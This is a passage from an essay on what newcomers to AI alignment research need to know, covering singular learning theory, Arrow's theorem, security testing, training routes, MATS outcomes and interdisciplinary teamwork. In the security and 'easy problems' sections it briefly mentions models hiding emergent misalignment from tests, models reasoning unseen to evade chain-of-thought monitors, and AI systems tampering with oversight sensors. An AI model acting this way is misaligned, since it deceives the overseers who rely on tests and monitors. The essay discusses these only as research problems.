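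Levine also describes a way to estimate λ without the geometry. Researchers add random noise to a trained network's parameters, let training pull them back and measure how much the error rises on average. A deep learning researcher mostly knows these methods already. *Patterning* (2026) uses λ to work out which of several equally accurate solutions a learner will favour. Someone can therefore use the theory without mastering algebraic geometry, but they can't contribute much to its proofs.

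It isn't yet clear how much this helps with alignment. The theorems are about Bayesian learners, while engineers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Levine points out that the theory doesn't guarantee that the favoured solution is the one the developers wanted. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) notes that the parameters have no unique role in such models, so developers can't always check this by inspecting them. The theory requires more background than any other work discussed here, but only people who choose this line of research need it.

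### Philosophy: whose values, and how to combine them

Even a perfect training method would leave open which values to train a system to follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates this normative question from the technical one of how to build the values in. He argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, not to identify the true moral theory. He cites Ronald Dworkin on rights and David Estlund on democratic authority as well as papers on machine learning.

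Researchers can often put off the question of how to combine different people's preferences. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) note in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussions assume one person and one AI system. With several people, somebody has to combine their preferences. For example, three people might each rank an assistant's possible responses differently when a user asks about a risky but legal diet.

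| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Answer | Warn and answer | Decline |
| **Ben** | Warn and answer | Decline | Answer |
| **Cleo** | Decline | Answer | Warn and answer |

Ana and Cleo prefer a plain answer to a warning, Ana and Ben prefer a warning to declining, and Ben and Cleo prefer declining to a plain answer. Majority voting therefore ranks the three options in a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century.

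In about 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking, with ties allowed. He required that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. He also required that the group's order of two options depend only on how each person orders those two, a condition known as independence. He proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet these conditions copy one person's strict preferences, whatever everyone else wants.

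With these three voters, any group ranking except a three-way tie lets one person get their way against the other two on some pair of options. For example, if the group ranks answering first, warning second and declining third, it prefers answering to declining, though only Ana does.

A three-way tie is also impossible. Suppose Ben and Cleo now prefer a plain answer to declining, but keep their other views. Nobody has changed how they rank answering against warning, or warning against declining, so by independence the group is still tied on both pairs. Answering and declining must then be tied too. But all three people now prefer answering to declining, so the group must too, which is a contradiction. One person must therefore be able to overrule the other two on at least one pair, and the rest of Arrow's proof shows that this person can do so on every pair.

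A familiar solution is to give two points for a first choice and one for a second. At first, every option gets three points. After Ben and Cleo change their minds, answering has five points, warning has three and declining has one. Answering is now ahead of warning, although nobody has changed which of those two they prefer. Whether an assistant trained on such scores warns users could therefore depend on how people rank a third option that the developers happened to include.

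A researcher who has never heard of Arrow's theorem may choose a rule like this without noticing. One who knows only that "Arrow proved fair voting impossible" may give up too soon, because the theorem covers only rankings. It doesn't apply if we also know how strongly each person cares and can compare this between people. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether such comparisons make sense.

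Anyone who combines many people's preferences needs to know the theorem and its conditions, which fit on a page. They also need to understand that a survey of what people want doesn't settle what a system ought to do. Moral and political philosophy are more than two thousand years old, and reading widely in them helps, but most of that reading isn't a prerequisite.

### Security: an adversary who knows the defence

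Suppose a researcher wants to show that a filter stops a model from answering dangerous requests. The filter might block 990 of a thousand known requests, but the people who wrote those requests weren't trying to get past it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By the same standard, the researcher should test the filter against skilled people who know how it works. Defences published without such testing have often failed.

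A researcher can borrow this standard from cryptography, but not the usual way of meeting it. Cryptographers keep only a key secret, and they can easily replace it if someone steals it. A trained filter has no key, and if someone finds a weakness, the developers may have to retrain it.

The standard also applies to research that isn't about security. Domingues and colleagues note that some remedies for emergent misalignment hide it, so that a model passes the usual tests but misbehaves in other contexts. When Schreiber and Goldstein tried to bring out misalignment in models that they had stopped training early, one did no worse than its secure-code control. But another, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like its fully trained version, so stopping early had worked less well than the ordinary tests suggested.

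In alignment, the adversary may also be the AI system itself. According to Levine, developers rely heavily on reading the text a model writes while it reasons, but newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. A monitor that works on a cooperative model may fail on one that is trying to avoid it. The proofs about debate already cover this case, because they limit what a dishonest prover can gain from any strategy available to it, including one designed with the debate's rules in mind.

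A newcomer therefore needs a principle from security that is over 140 years old and can be stated in a sentence, though applying it well takes practice. The mathematics of ciphers helps with some problems, such as obfuscated arguments, but isn't needed to test a filter.

### One burden or several

These problems have few prerequisites in common. A person could test fine-tuned models without knowing any complexity theory, or prove theorems about debate without having trained a network. Levine's survey has a section for each mathematical field and ends each with a problem for mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety. One problem is to find how long a proof two programs must be able to search for before they reliably cooperate with each other, which takes mathematical logic and almost no deep learning. So although Premise 3 is true of alignment as a whole, many individual problems depend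 mainly on one discipline.

The amount newcomers must learn also varies widely between research areas. Fine-tuning studies require a few courses, while singular learning theory can require several years of mathematics. In Jones's terms, alignment looks like several overlapping circles of knowledge of different sizes.

But the lines of work depend on each other. Whether stopping early fixes a model is partly a question about security, and a debate can't train a system well if its designers have chosen the wrong people as judges. Levine describes how an imaginary tool for proving inequalities could fail. It might prove a weaker statement than its user meant because the developers defined the task badly. It might do well in tests but badly in practice because the test problems were too much like the training problems. Someone who sees only that the tool has failed needs some knowledge of each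 stage to work out what went wrong.

A newcomer who wants to solve one problem can often stay within one discipline, but judging whether a whole system is aligned requires knowing something about all four, or working with people who do.

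## How long newcomers train: a month, or years

Two well-known guides for newcomers to alignment differ widely on how long to study before starting research. Neel Nanda, who now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommends spending at most a month on the basics. John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, lists about two dozen subjects to study. He later wrote that making progress on the hardest problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. Nanda and Wentworth have different research and readers in mind, so both could be right.

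### Studying widely or starting at once

Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) is for students who want to work on problems that nobody yet understands. He reasons that if a field's own tools were enough for such a problem, people would already understand it, so researchers have to bring in tools from other fields. Since nobody can say in advance which tools will help, he recommends learning a little about many subjects. A first course teaches people which questions they can answer with a subject and what to look up later, and each further course in that subject adds less.

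Wentworth lists 24 subjects and books beyond what a good school teaches, including linear algebra, algorithms, information theory, game theory, biology and statistical mechanics. Some of their connections to alignment are far from obvious. For example, economists model how traders who want different things arrive at prices, and Wentworth thinks a similar model might describe a single mind whose parts want different things. He advises students to keep ten or twenty hard problems in mind and try each new tool on one of them.

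Nobody has to finish the list before starting. Wentworth calls it "a sum, not a logical-and", meaning that each subject adds to the ideas a person can draw on. One reader objected that the list was too long to cover in a reasonable time, compared it to designing one's own doctorate, and recommended finding an experienced mentor instead. Another reported four years later that they had studied more or less everything on it but did not yet know whether it would help improve the world.

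Nanda's guide of September 2025 sets a much faster pace, allowing a month for the basics. A beginner still builds a small transformer in that month, and also learns a few standard techniques. In one exercise, the beginner gives a language model 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, records the numbers inside the model each time, and subtracts the sad average from the happy average. Adding this difference to the model's internal numbers as it writes should make its answers more cheerful. The exercise requires some linear algebra and code, but no complexity theory or moral philosophy.

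The beginner then spends two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each, which nobody else needs to see. Larger projects follow, in stretches of a week or two, and after each stretch the beginner drops the project by default unless it looks promising. Nanda wants people to begin with skills they can practise quickly, such as running an experiment and working out what went wrong. Choosing good research problems takes longer to learn, because it can take months to find out whether a choice was good, so he tells beginners not to worry about it yet.

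He also warns against spending months reading papers first. This delays practice and, because the field changes quickly, can teach people the wrong things. For a while, many researchers published small improvements to sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating the features that a model represents. Nanda, who wrote some of these papers, now thinks that such work is mostly no longer worthwhile. Newcomers who learn the field from its literature often take up topics that experienced researchers have already left.

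But he describes mechanistic interpretability as unusually easy to learn alone, because it has plenty of teaching materials, needs little computing power and gives quick results. His one-month estimate is therefore for one of the easier ways into alignment, and he doesn't suggest that it applies to the others.

Long preparation has critics even for the more conceptual research that Wentworth does. Thomas Kwa had been training for about a year when he answered the LessWrong forum question *Build knowledge base first or backchain*. He thought that working through Wentworth's guide meant too much study before any contact with the problem. Someone who wants to design a conservative AI system, in the sense of one that avoids drastic or unfamiliar actions, must first decide what they mean by "conservative", and then whether the idea is worth making precise. Kwa counts both steps as philosophy,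 and a textbook on dynamical systems helps with neither. Students in an established field learn the mathematics that earlier researchers found useful, but in a field without a paradigm, almost any mathematics might turn out to be useful. Kwa found it a little perverse to learn it all before trying smaller problems that other people had already isolated.

For conceptual work, Kwa advised people to learn how to do research first, for instance by doing half a PhD or working with someone experienced. Half a PhD takes more than three years at the median pace for American doctorates in the physical sciences. He and Wentworth disagree less about the number of years than about whether to spend them studying or doing research.

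### What the month leaves out

Nanda assumes that readers starting the month already know some Python and the basic ideas of machine learning. An earlier list of prerequisites by Nanda and Smith also includes linear algebra, probability and calculus. They want beginners to understand linear algebra deeply but say the basics of the other two are enough, and they think most people wildly overestimate the skills required.

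They don't estimate how long the prerequisites take. A rough estimate might allow four weeks of full-time study for each of the five subjects (linear algebra, probability, calculus, Python and introductory machine learning) and eight weeks, the most Nanda allows, for his basics and short projects. A philosopher who has studied none of the five would then need 28 weeks. A mathematics graduate who has never programmed could skip three, and a software engineer who remembers some calculus could skip two.

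We can use the same assumption to estimate how long Wentworth's list would take to finish. The mathematician has probably covered about six of the 24 subjects, the engineer about three, and the philosopher perhaps one, since logic courses teach proof writing.

| | Mathematics graduate | Software engineer | Philosopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prerequisites still to learn (weeks)** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Nanda's basics and short projects (weeks)** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
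| **Total before larger projects (weeks)** | 16 | 20 | 28 |
| **The rest of Wentworth's list (weeks)** | 72 | 84 | 92 |

The month in Nanda's route is only a quarter of the mathematician's total training time and a seventh of the philosopher's. Most of the training comes before that month, and many of Nanda's readers have already done it at university or at work. A suitable degree also saves a much larger share of the time on this short route than on Wentworth's list. The mathematician finishes Nanda's route in 43 percent less time than the philosopher, but Wentworth's list in only 22 percent less, because no single degree covers much of the list.

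Four weeks is probably too long for basic Python and too short for linear algebra, which took Wentworth three textbooks and four courses. The table also leaves out habits that people pick up during a degree, such as checking proofs or debugging, and a philosopher without them would learn more slowly. The order would change on other problems. For example, an engineer may need a term of political philosophy before working on how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, while the philosopher may be ready to start.

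Even the philosopher's 28 weeks are far shorter than a physics postdoc's training, since a four-year degree followed by a doctorate at the median pace takes over ten years. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth says that he means a physics postdoc's level of skill and not the qualification, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He had tried to train people faster and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study.

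His comparison mixes ability with knowledge, though, and only the knowledge counts toward what newcomers must learn. In a reply below the post, he explained that he had chosen physicists mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, and that a motivated person could in principle learn most of it alone. If he is right, newcomers do need those years of study. But physics departments also select very able students, and if that is why physicists do well, others would gain much less from the same years of study.

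The two estimates are also for different levels of skill. After Nanda's months, a person can begin research in one area, while Wentworth has in mind someone who can look at a problem others have failed to solve and see where to start. Nanda took a short route. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the most important thing had been not wasting five years on a PhD, though he was laughing when he said it. He also credited luck. He joined mechanistic interpretability when it was tiny, and in a small, fast-growing field a person can soon be among the most experienced, whatever their talent. His rise is therefore better evidence of the advantages of arriving early than of how much the field requires people to know.

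### What happened to people who trained

Nanda mentors newcomers mainly through MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a programme in Berkeley and London that pairs them with established researchers. He says people entirely new to mechanistic interpretability often publish at a leading conference within a few months of joining his group, which seems like strong evidence for short training.

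The MATS programme lasts 12 weeks. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, it had taken 446 fellows in four years, and they had co-written more than 150 papers. Fellows can also apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months (*Launch your career in AI alignment & security*), so those who stay on train for nine to fifteen months in total. MATS reports that 80 percent of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security.

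The most detailed figures are in MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's records. One part, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, counts fellows who published at least once after the programme. Among fellows from winter 2023–24 to summer 2025, 69 of the 116 who left without an extension (59 percent) had published by the time of the count, as had 134 of the 179 who stayed for an extension (75 percent). Only 12 of the 87 fellows from the following winter had published, but they had had about six months to do so, compared with about two years for the fellows of summer 2024.

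*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, which covers 36 fellows, counts forum posts and code as publications, as well as papers. By that standard 75 percent had published, but conferences had accepted work from about 43 percent. Within five months, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety, while 17 percent had found no job by December 2024. Another 22 percent were doing a PhD, so for some fellows the programme came before or during a much longer training.

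Many fellows also arrive with a lot of training. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 48 percent of that cohort's 63 fellows were studying for a degree. Applicants have become more qualified since then. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another part of the 2026 analysis, shows that the doctoral share rose from 20 percent in summer 2024 to 28 percent in winter 2025–26, while the share with a bachelor's degree fell from 44 to 35 percent. Formal experience isn't essential, though. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, someone with no machine learning on their résumé describes winning a place with OpenAI's safety team for autumn 2026.

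That person was one of the few applicants who got in. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment written on MATS's behalf. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that MATS made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 percent, in summer 2026. Depending on the mentor, applicants may face reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews.

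For experimental work that summer, MATS used language models to score applicants. Research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. Mathematics was a fifth of the technical part, or 7 percent of the total. MATS also reduced the research score to 60 percent of its value if the applicant's experience came from a distant subject. Suppose MATS treats philosophy as distant, and two applicants both score 8 out of 10 for research, one for work on neural networks and the other for work in philosophy. The first gets 4 points towards the total and the second gets 2.4. To catch up, the philosopher would need a technical score 4.6 points higher.

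This selection makes the 12-week programme look more effective than it is. Across both groups of fellows up to summer 2025, 69 percent had published. If 60 percent would have published anyway, because MATS had picked people who were already good at research, the programme would be responsible for nine percentage points. Nobody knows how many would have published anyway, but in the two most recent cohorts studied, an applicant's earlier publication record was the best predictor of whether they would publish again.

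Fellows' own accounts also suggest that the effect is smaller than the headline. In the 2024 survey *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10 percent said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. When another survey in 2025 asked what had helped, 32 people named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A reference is very useful to a beginner, but it doesn't reduce how much they need to know. The 2025 survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

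Selection can also hide how much prior knowledge matters. MATS found that scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors later rated them. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the other details of the application together explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. These results don't show that coding hardly matters, because mentors rated only people who had been good enough to get in. Small differences in coding skill may not matter among those people, but someone who couldn't code at all might have failed badly and would not be in the data.

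### Easy entry and easy problems

Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that even if newcomers can contribute after a few months, most do so by choosing easy problems, like the drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He illustrates this with two imaginary graduates. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check it. A system guarding a vault, for example, might know that a thief has tampered with the cameras while the guards see nothing wrong on their screens. Bob works on debate. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to another kind of work. Bob has some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

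The effect adds up quickly. In a hypothetical group of 100 newcomers, half work on hard problems and half on easy ones. After six months, a tenth of those on hard problems and four fifths of those on easy problems have results. If funders renew only the people with results, 5 remain on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. The share working on hard problems has fallen from a half to a ninth, although nobody decided that the easy problems matter more.

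Wentworth acknowledges that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. The argument is a good reason not to treat a line of research's popularity as evidence of its value, but it can't show that the research has no value. Wentworth relies for that on a separate judgement that most alignment research misses the problems on which human survival depends. He assumes this in the post and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

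He also thinks that people turn away from hard problems before they have properly tried them. Carol, another of his imaginary researchers, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and goes back to an easier problem. Afterwards she justifies the choice, perhaps by saying that solving the easier problem will help a little. In his experience, physicists are much more likely to see a way to begin. So on his account the hard problems take years of training, though a short training may be enough for the easier ones.

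Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, sorts problems differently. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments can understand it. They are then unlikely to allow the release of a system that still has the problem. Suppose a new system sometimes insults its users and also reasons badly about unfamiliar moral questions. The company notices the insults and delays the release until researchers fix them, then releases the system with its bad moral reasoning unchanged. Dai concludes that work on legible problems can do little good or even some harm, because it leaves less time to solve the obscure ones, and that making obscure problems easier to understand may be the best thing to do.

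Dai's distinction supports part of Wentworth's complaint, since funders and researchers also find legible problems easier to recognise. But a legible problem can be very hard. The danger of a system that wins arguments by trickery is easy to see, yet the proofs about debate still took research-level complexity theory. An obscure problem may also not need a physicist. Some of the obscure problems that concern Dai are philosophical, and a philosopher might be able to start work on them sooner than on research into neural networks.

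His argument also depends on leaders holding systems back over problems they can see, and one commenter doubted in 2025 that they would. Dai mentions a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving a visible problem in today's models may be a necessary step towards solving a less visible one in later models. If so, a newcomer who starts with an easy problem might be learning what the harder one requires.

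Several readers of Wentworth's post defended working where progress is possible. One reviewer argued that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation. Whether it is depends partly on how much time there is. Suppose an easy result is worth 1 point and a hard one 20. A newcomer has an even chance of an easy result each year, which is worth half a point a year on average. Without further study, their chance of a hard result is 1 percent a year, worth a fifth of a point. After five years of study it is 10 percent, worth 2 points a year. Over twenty years, a newcomer who studies first can expect 30 points, compared with 10 from working on easy problems throughout. Over six years, studying first yields only 2 points, compared with 3. With these invented numbers, studying first is better only if the research will still matter about seven years from now. Two people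 who agree about which problems are important could therefore give newcomers opposite advice because one expects very powerful AI much sooner.

It also isn't clear which problems are the core ones. Another commenter pointed out that theorists list different core problems, so most of the lists must be wrong somewhere, and a person who spends ten years on the wrong problem has also wasted their time. A reviewer who liked much of the post still thought that people with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

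Wentworth's description of the newcomers has also been disputed. He blames the shortage of skill on recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which he thinks bring in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates from ordinary universities. According to a reply from MATS's side, only about a fifth of fellows in its previous four programmes had been undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. Personal recommendations brought in the most applicants, and student groups ranked sixth among the main sources. These figures count against his account of recruitment, but they don't show that fellows know what a physicist knows, since a professional may have spent ten years writing software without using most of the mathematics on Wentworth's list.

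MATS could settle part of the argument about training fairly easily. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 applicants; 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff were probably much alike, so comparing their publications over the next few years, leaving out anyone who later got a place, would give a fair idea of what the 12 weeks add. To measure the full time it takes to enter the field, somebody would also need to record how long each newcomer spent on each discipline before their first useful result, and to include the people who gave up.

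Testing the claim about easy problems is harder, because anyone can call a problem easy once a beginner has solved it. Researchers who disagree about alignment could rank open problems before anyone starts on them, then check some years later which results others still used. If newcomers with a few months' training had solved a good share of the highly ranked problems, that would be strong evidence against Wentworth's account.

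His claim about physicists could be tested sooner. Someone could give the same description of Alice's problem to physics postdocs, first-year physics doctoral students and computer science graduates, allow each a week, and have judges rate the proposed approaches without knowing who wrote them. If the postdocs did much better than the first-year students, the extra years of physics would be a likely reason, though part of the gap could come from weaker students dropping out along the way. If the first-year students did just as well, those extra years would seem unnecessary, at least for finding a place to start.

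## What one researcher must know and what a team can supply

Premise 4 is that a person who contributes to alignment must personally know much of what its problems require. How plausible this is depends on what counts as knowing something. A mathematician who proves new theorems about debate clearly knows complexity theory. An engineer may be able to follow her explanation of a theorem and ask a sensible question about it, but not prove one himself. Another colleague may know only that such theorems exist and whom to ask about them.

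The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have studied people in the engineer's position. They call the ability to do original work contributory expertise. A 2008 American Scientist review of one of their books describes it as enough skill and unspoken know-how to take a full part in an activity. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk fluently with specialists about work one can't do oneself. Collins gained it by spending years among the physicists who built LIGO, the American gravitational-wave detectors.

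*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument that Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, LIGO's director. The physicists had a 40-metre prototype and were building detectors four kilometres long. Barish argued that the prototype had already brought the noise down to the level the large detectors needed, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large detectors would need to get enough light. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new kinds of noise, though he thought dealing with them would be tedious engineering. Collins couldn't have built a detector, but he knew enough to find a weakness in Barish's argument.

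Harry Collins had been immersed in gravitational-wave physics for nearly a decade when he passed a test in which judges tried to tell his answers from a physicist's, and the organisers had banned mathematical questions. Collins and Evans also insist that reading isn't enough. In 1996 Joseph Weber published a paper linking his own early claims to have detected gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. It looked like any other scientific paper, but the specialists ignored it, and an outsider who had only read the literature wouldn't have known that.

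The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* doubted that interactional expertise is worth so much. He argued that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the test, because the physicist knows mathematics, instruments and how to handle data. Collins himself thought the decision about LIGO's noise belonged to Barish. Interactional expertise seems more useful for finding the right question than for settling it.

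### Three people and one project

Suppose a machine learning engineer, a mathematician and a philosopher want to build an assistant that gives advice on diet and medicines. They plan to train it by debate so that ordinary people can judge answers they couldn't check alone. The engineer trains the debaters, the mathematician designs the debate rules and proves what they guarantee, and the philosopher works out what counts as a good answer when the judges disagree.

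The engineer notices that judges find the debates easier to read when each round divides an argument into ten subclaims instead of three, and he sees this as a question of layout. But if the mathematician has used the prover-estimator protocol, the computing power her guarantee requires includes a factor of 8 for every subclaim, so his change raises the combined factor from 512 to about a billion. He needs to know that the theorem has a limit and that the limit depends partly on the number of subclaims, but he doesn't need to be able to prove the theorem.

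The mathematician can also learn from him that training produces debaters who do well against the opponents they faced, whereas her theorem is about debaters who play as well as the rules allow. She can then ask how often an honest debater beats the strongest dishonest one he has managed to train, and perhaps look for a theorem about imperfect players.

The philosopher might want answers to respect people's right to take risks with their own health. To train a model to do that, the engineer needs a score, and the model will learn whatever raises it. If the score rewards answers that leave the choice to the user, the assistant may learn to end every answer with "it's up to you" and leave out the warning. The philosopher has to understand training well enough to foresee this. Her two teammates have to learn from her that the judges' approval isn't the same as a good answer, and that some ways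 of combining rankings let an irrelevant option change the result.

| | Does original work on | Must be able to discuss | Only needs to know exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer** | Training the debaters | What the proof assumes, and how a score can misrepresent the judges | The proof itself, theories of rights |
| **Mathematician** | The rules of debate | Where training falls short of the theory, and what the score stands for | Learning-rate schedules, theories of rights |
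| **Philosopher** | What counts as a good answer | How a score shapes a model, and what debate can't guarantee | The proof, learning-rate schedules |

Even talking can be hard for people from different disciplines, because they use the same words differently. *Common Interests Without Common Expertise* (Chan and Wheeler, 2023) describes a workshop where 45 people, including biologists, physicists and engineers, named their favourite small organism. Some chose a bacterium and others a squirrel. In the imagined project, the philosopher might use "value" to mean a moral principle while the engineer uses it to mean an estimate of future reward, and they could talk for some time before noticing.

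Learning that a tool exists takes little time, but that knowledge doesn't help if nobody realises the tool is needed. None of these three people works on security. If one of them has heard that defences should be tested against attackers who know how they work, the team can find a security specialist in a week. If none of them has, the assistant will pass the team's own tests, and they won't notice the gap until someone exploits it.

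If it takes four years to learn to do original work in a discipline and three months to learn to discuss it, one person who wanted to do all three jobs would study for twelve years, while each member of the team would study for four and a half. Collins and Evans give a year or two as a typical spell of fieldwork, and if learning to discuss a discipline took that long, each member would study for six to eight years. Three months seems more realistic for a single project, since each person needs only the part of the others' work that touches their own. Someone who had to judge whether a whole field was on the right track would need longer.

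Not everyone has to learn everyone else's language, which would take six separate pieces of learning with three disciplines and twelve with four. *Trading zones revisited* (Collins, Evans and Gorman, 2017) describes an arrangement that requires less learning, in which a group sends a few ambassadors to live among another group and come back able to represent its thinking. Gravitational-wave physicists needed astronomers to point telescopes wherever a signal seemed to come from, and in 2016 a physicist told his colleagues by email that the astronomers would prefer more alerts to fewer. One ambassador could serve a team with four disciplines by learning three languages. The others have to trust what the ambassador tells them, and the team has a serious problem if that person leaves.

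A team can also recruit someone from the other discipline or buy a finished product from that discipline. Buying works when the buyer can specify the product completely. Someone who installs a seismometer near a gravitational-wave detector doesn't need to know that the detector is there. But when Collins and his colleagues hired a software firm to write a program for their experiments, the firm did only what the researchers had specified and charged extra for anything they thought of later. The researchers eventually employed a programmer, who became part of their team.

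The imagined team would face the same problem if it hired a philosopher only to write a ten-page report on fairness. Some of the questions it most needed her to answer would not come up until after she had left, when the model began to behave oddly. Collins and colleagues are pessimistic about projects in which each discipline delivers its part and everyone expects the parts to fit. Somebody still has to understand how the parts fit together, and that person needs at least interactional expertise in every discipline involved.

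Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a claim about every contributor. Each team member needs deep knowledge of one discipline and limited knowledge of the others, and at least one member needs to know much more than that.

### How alignment already divides the work

In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, Ryan Kidd reports on 31 interviews that MATS conducted in early 2024 with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. He sorts the people safety teams want into three types. Connectors link theory to experiments and open up new lines of work, iterators are strong experimentalists, and amplifiers help projects grow, for example by managing people. MATS has listed Paul Christiano as a connector and Neel Nanda as an iterator.

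Connectors are the people most likely to need several disciplines. They are also the hardest to train, since they need long study, debate and immersion in the field's discussions, while iterators and amplifiers can learn much of their work on the job. No type of organisation in MATS's table ranks connectors first. Safety teams at the largest AI companies most want iterators, to clear a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also most want iterators, while those with ten to thirty most want amplifiers. Even for independent research, iterators rank ahead of connectors. About 18 months later, on the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called amplifiers the low-hanging fruit for field-building.

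If employers are right about what they need, most people entering alignment don't have to know much outside one discipline. But an organisation hires for the projects it already has, and its vacancies don't include roles for people who would start different ones. The interviews may therefore understate how useful connectors would be to the field as a whole, though they are better evidence about how a newcomer can get a job.

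The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project divides the labour differently, by asking specialists to work within their own fields. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* presents problems as questions for particular disciplines and advises readers to go straight to their own instead of reading the whole list. Cognitive scientists, for example, can work on how to train AI systems when the people judging them have biases and limited attention. The institute's staff have already done some of the work of identifying where each discipline might help. However, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates, so the list isn't a neutral guide to what alignment needs.

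UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* didn't require experience in alignment and welcomed people "just beginning to explore" the subject. More than 800 people from 42 countries applied, and the institute shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted applicant had about four weeks with a research sponsor, who helped to improve the proposal before independent reviewers assessed it. Nanda also allows beginners four weeks to learn the basics of mechanistic interpretability, but these applicants could spend the time connecting a subject they already knew to alignment.

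UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes some of the grant winners. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect what people do. One of their topics is memory. A human negotiator can't forget the other side's lowest price on request, but a developer can delete it from an AI system's memory. This gives people who design negotiations between AI systems options that designers of human institutions have never had. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford work on the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Existing procedures produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The one they are developing is meant to settle on solutions with known probabilities.

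The economists in particular are applying their own expertise to a new subject. The sponsor's role resembles the ambassador's, and grantees can also discuss ideas throughout the project with an expert who has a background in alignment. This support matters because other terms of the grant look more like the arrangement that failed with the software firm. Applicants had to list their deliverables in advance, and the institute pays monthly in arrears against milestones. A specialist who discovers halfway through that the original question was wrong will need a sponsor willing to change the milestones.

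The first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The grants show that specialists can write proposals that expert reviewers think worth funding, but not yet that the specialists will solve anything. Some winners were also hardly newcomers, such as LawZero, the non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. This route may narrow in future. UK AISI had said that it would open another round in the summer of 2026, but according to *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely this year. The institute expects to offer other academic grants.

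Someone has to find the connections before a funder can advertise them. Nora Ammann, who has worked on bringing researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, proposes treating this as research in its own right, with two activities. Domain scanning means searching other fields for ideas that might help with a given problem, without trying to survey everything. Epistemic translation means understanding such an idea, working out why it matters for the problem, and putting it in a form that people working on the problem can use.

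Her reason is that researchers tend to choose among models within their own tradition and rarely ask whether the tradition suits the problem. An economist studying growth might compare two standard models that both treat people as rational and the economy as in equilibrium. Economists who dropped those assumptions did so by borrowing from physics and psychology. Ammann thinks it is especially valuable to try several ways of framing a problem before committing to one in a field like alignment, which hasn't settled on its basic concepts.

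Wentworth's study guide asks each student to search other fields for useful ideas personally. If twenty researchers each spend four weeks searching evolutionary biology, for example, that takes 80 weeks of work. If one person instead spends 20 weeks on it and writes an account that the others can read in a week, the total is about 40. If there is nothing useful to find, the field loses 20 weeks instead of 80. The time saved grows with the number of people who would otherwise have done the search.

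The weak point is the written account. Collins and colleagues think translation between distant disciplines is always incomplete, so their ambassadors stay around to answer questions. A one-line version of Arrow's theorem without its conditions, for example, would mislead engineers who relied on it. Ammann regards formalisation as the main obstacle between technical and non-technical fields. A computer scientist may know that philosophers have written a great deal about justice and still have nothing to put into a program. So translators reduce what most researchers must learn only if they know both fields well themselves, and such people are probably as scarce as MATS's connectors.

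### The price of crossing disciplines

Interdisciplinary research has drawbacks for the people who do it, even though universities and funders encourage it. *Why, with whom, and how to conduct interdisciplinary research* (Vladova, Haase and Friesike, 2025) reviews 179 publications on the subject from the researcher's point of view. In one of them, Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko (2017) found that scientists who did more interdisciplinary work tended to publish less but gained citations and visibility.

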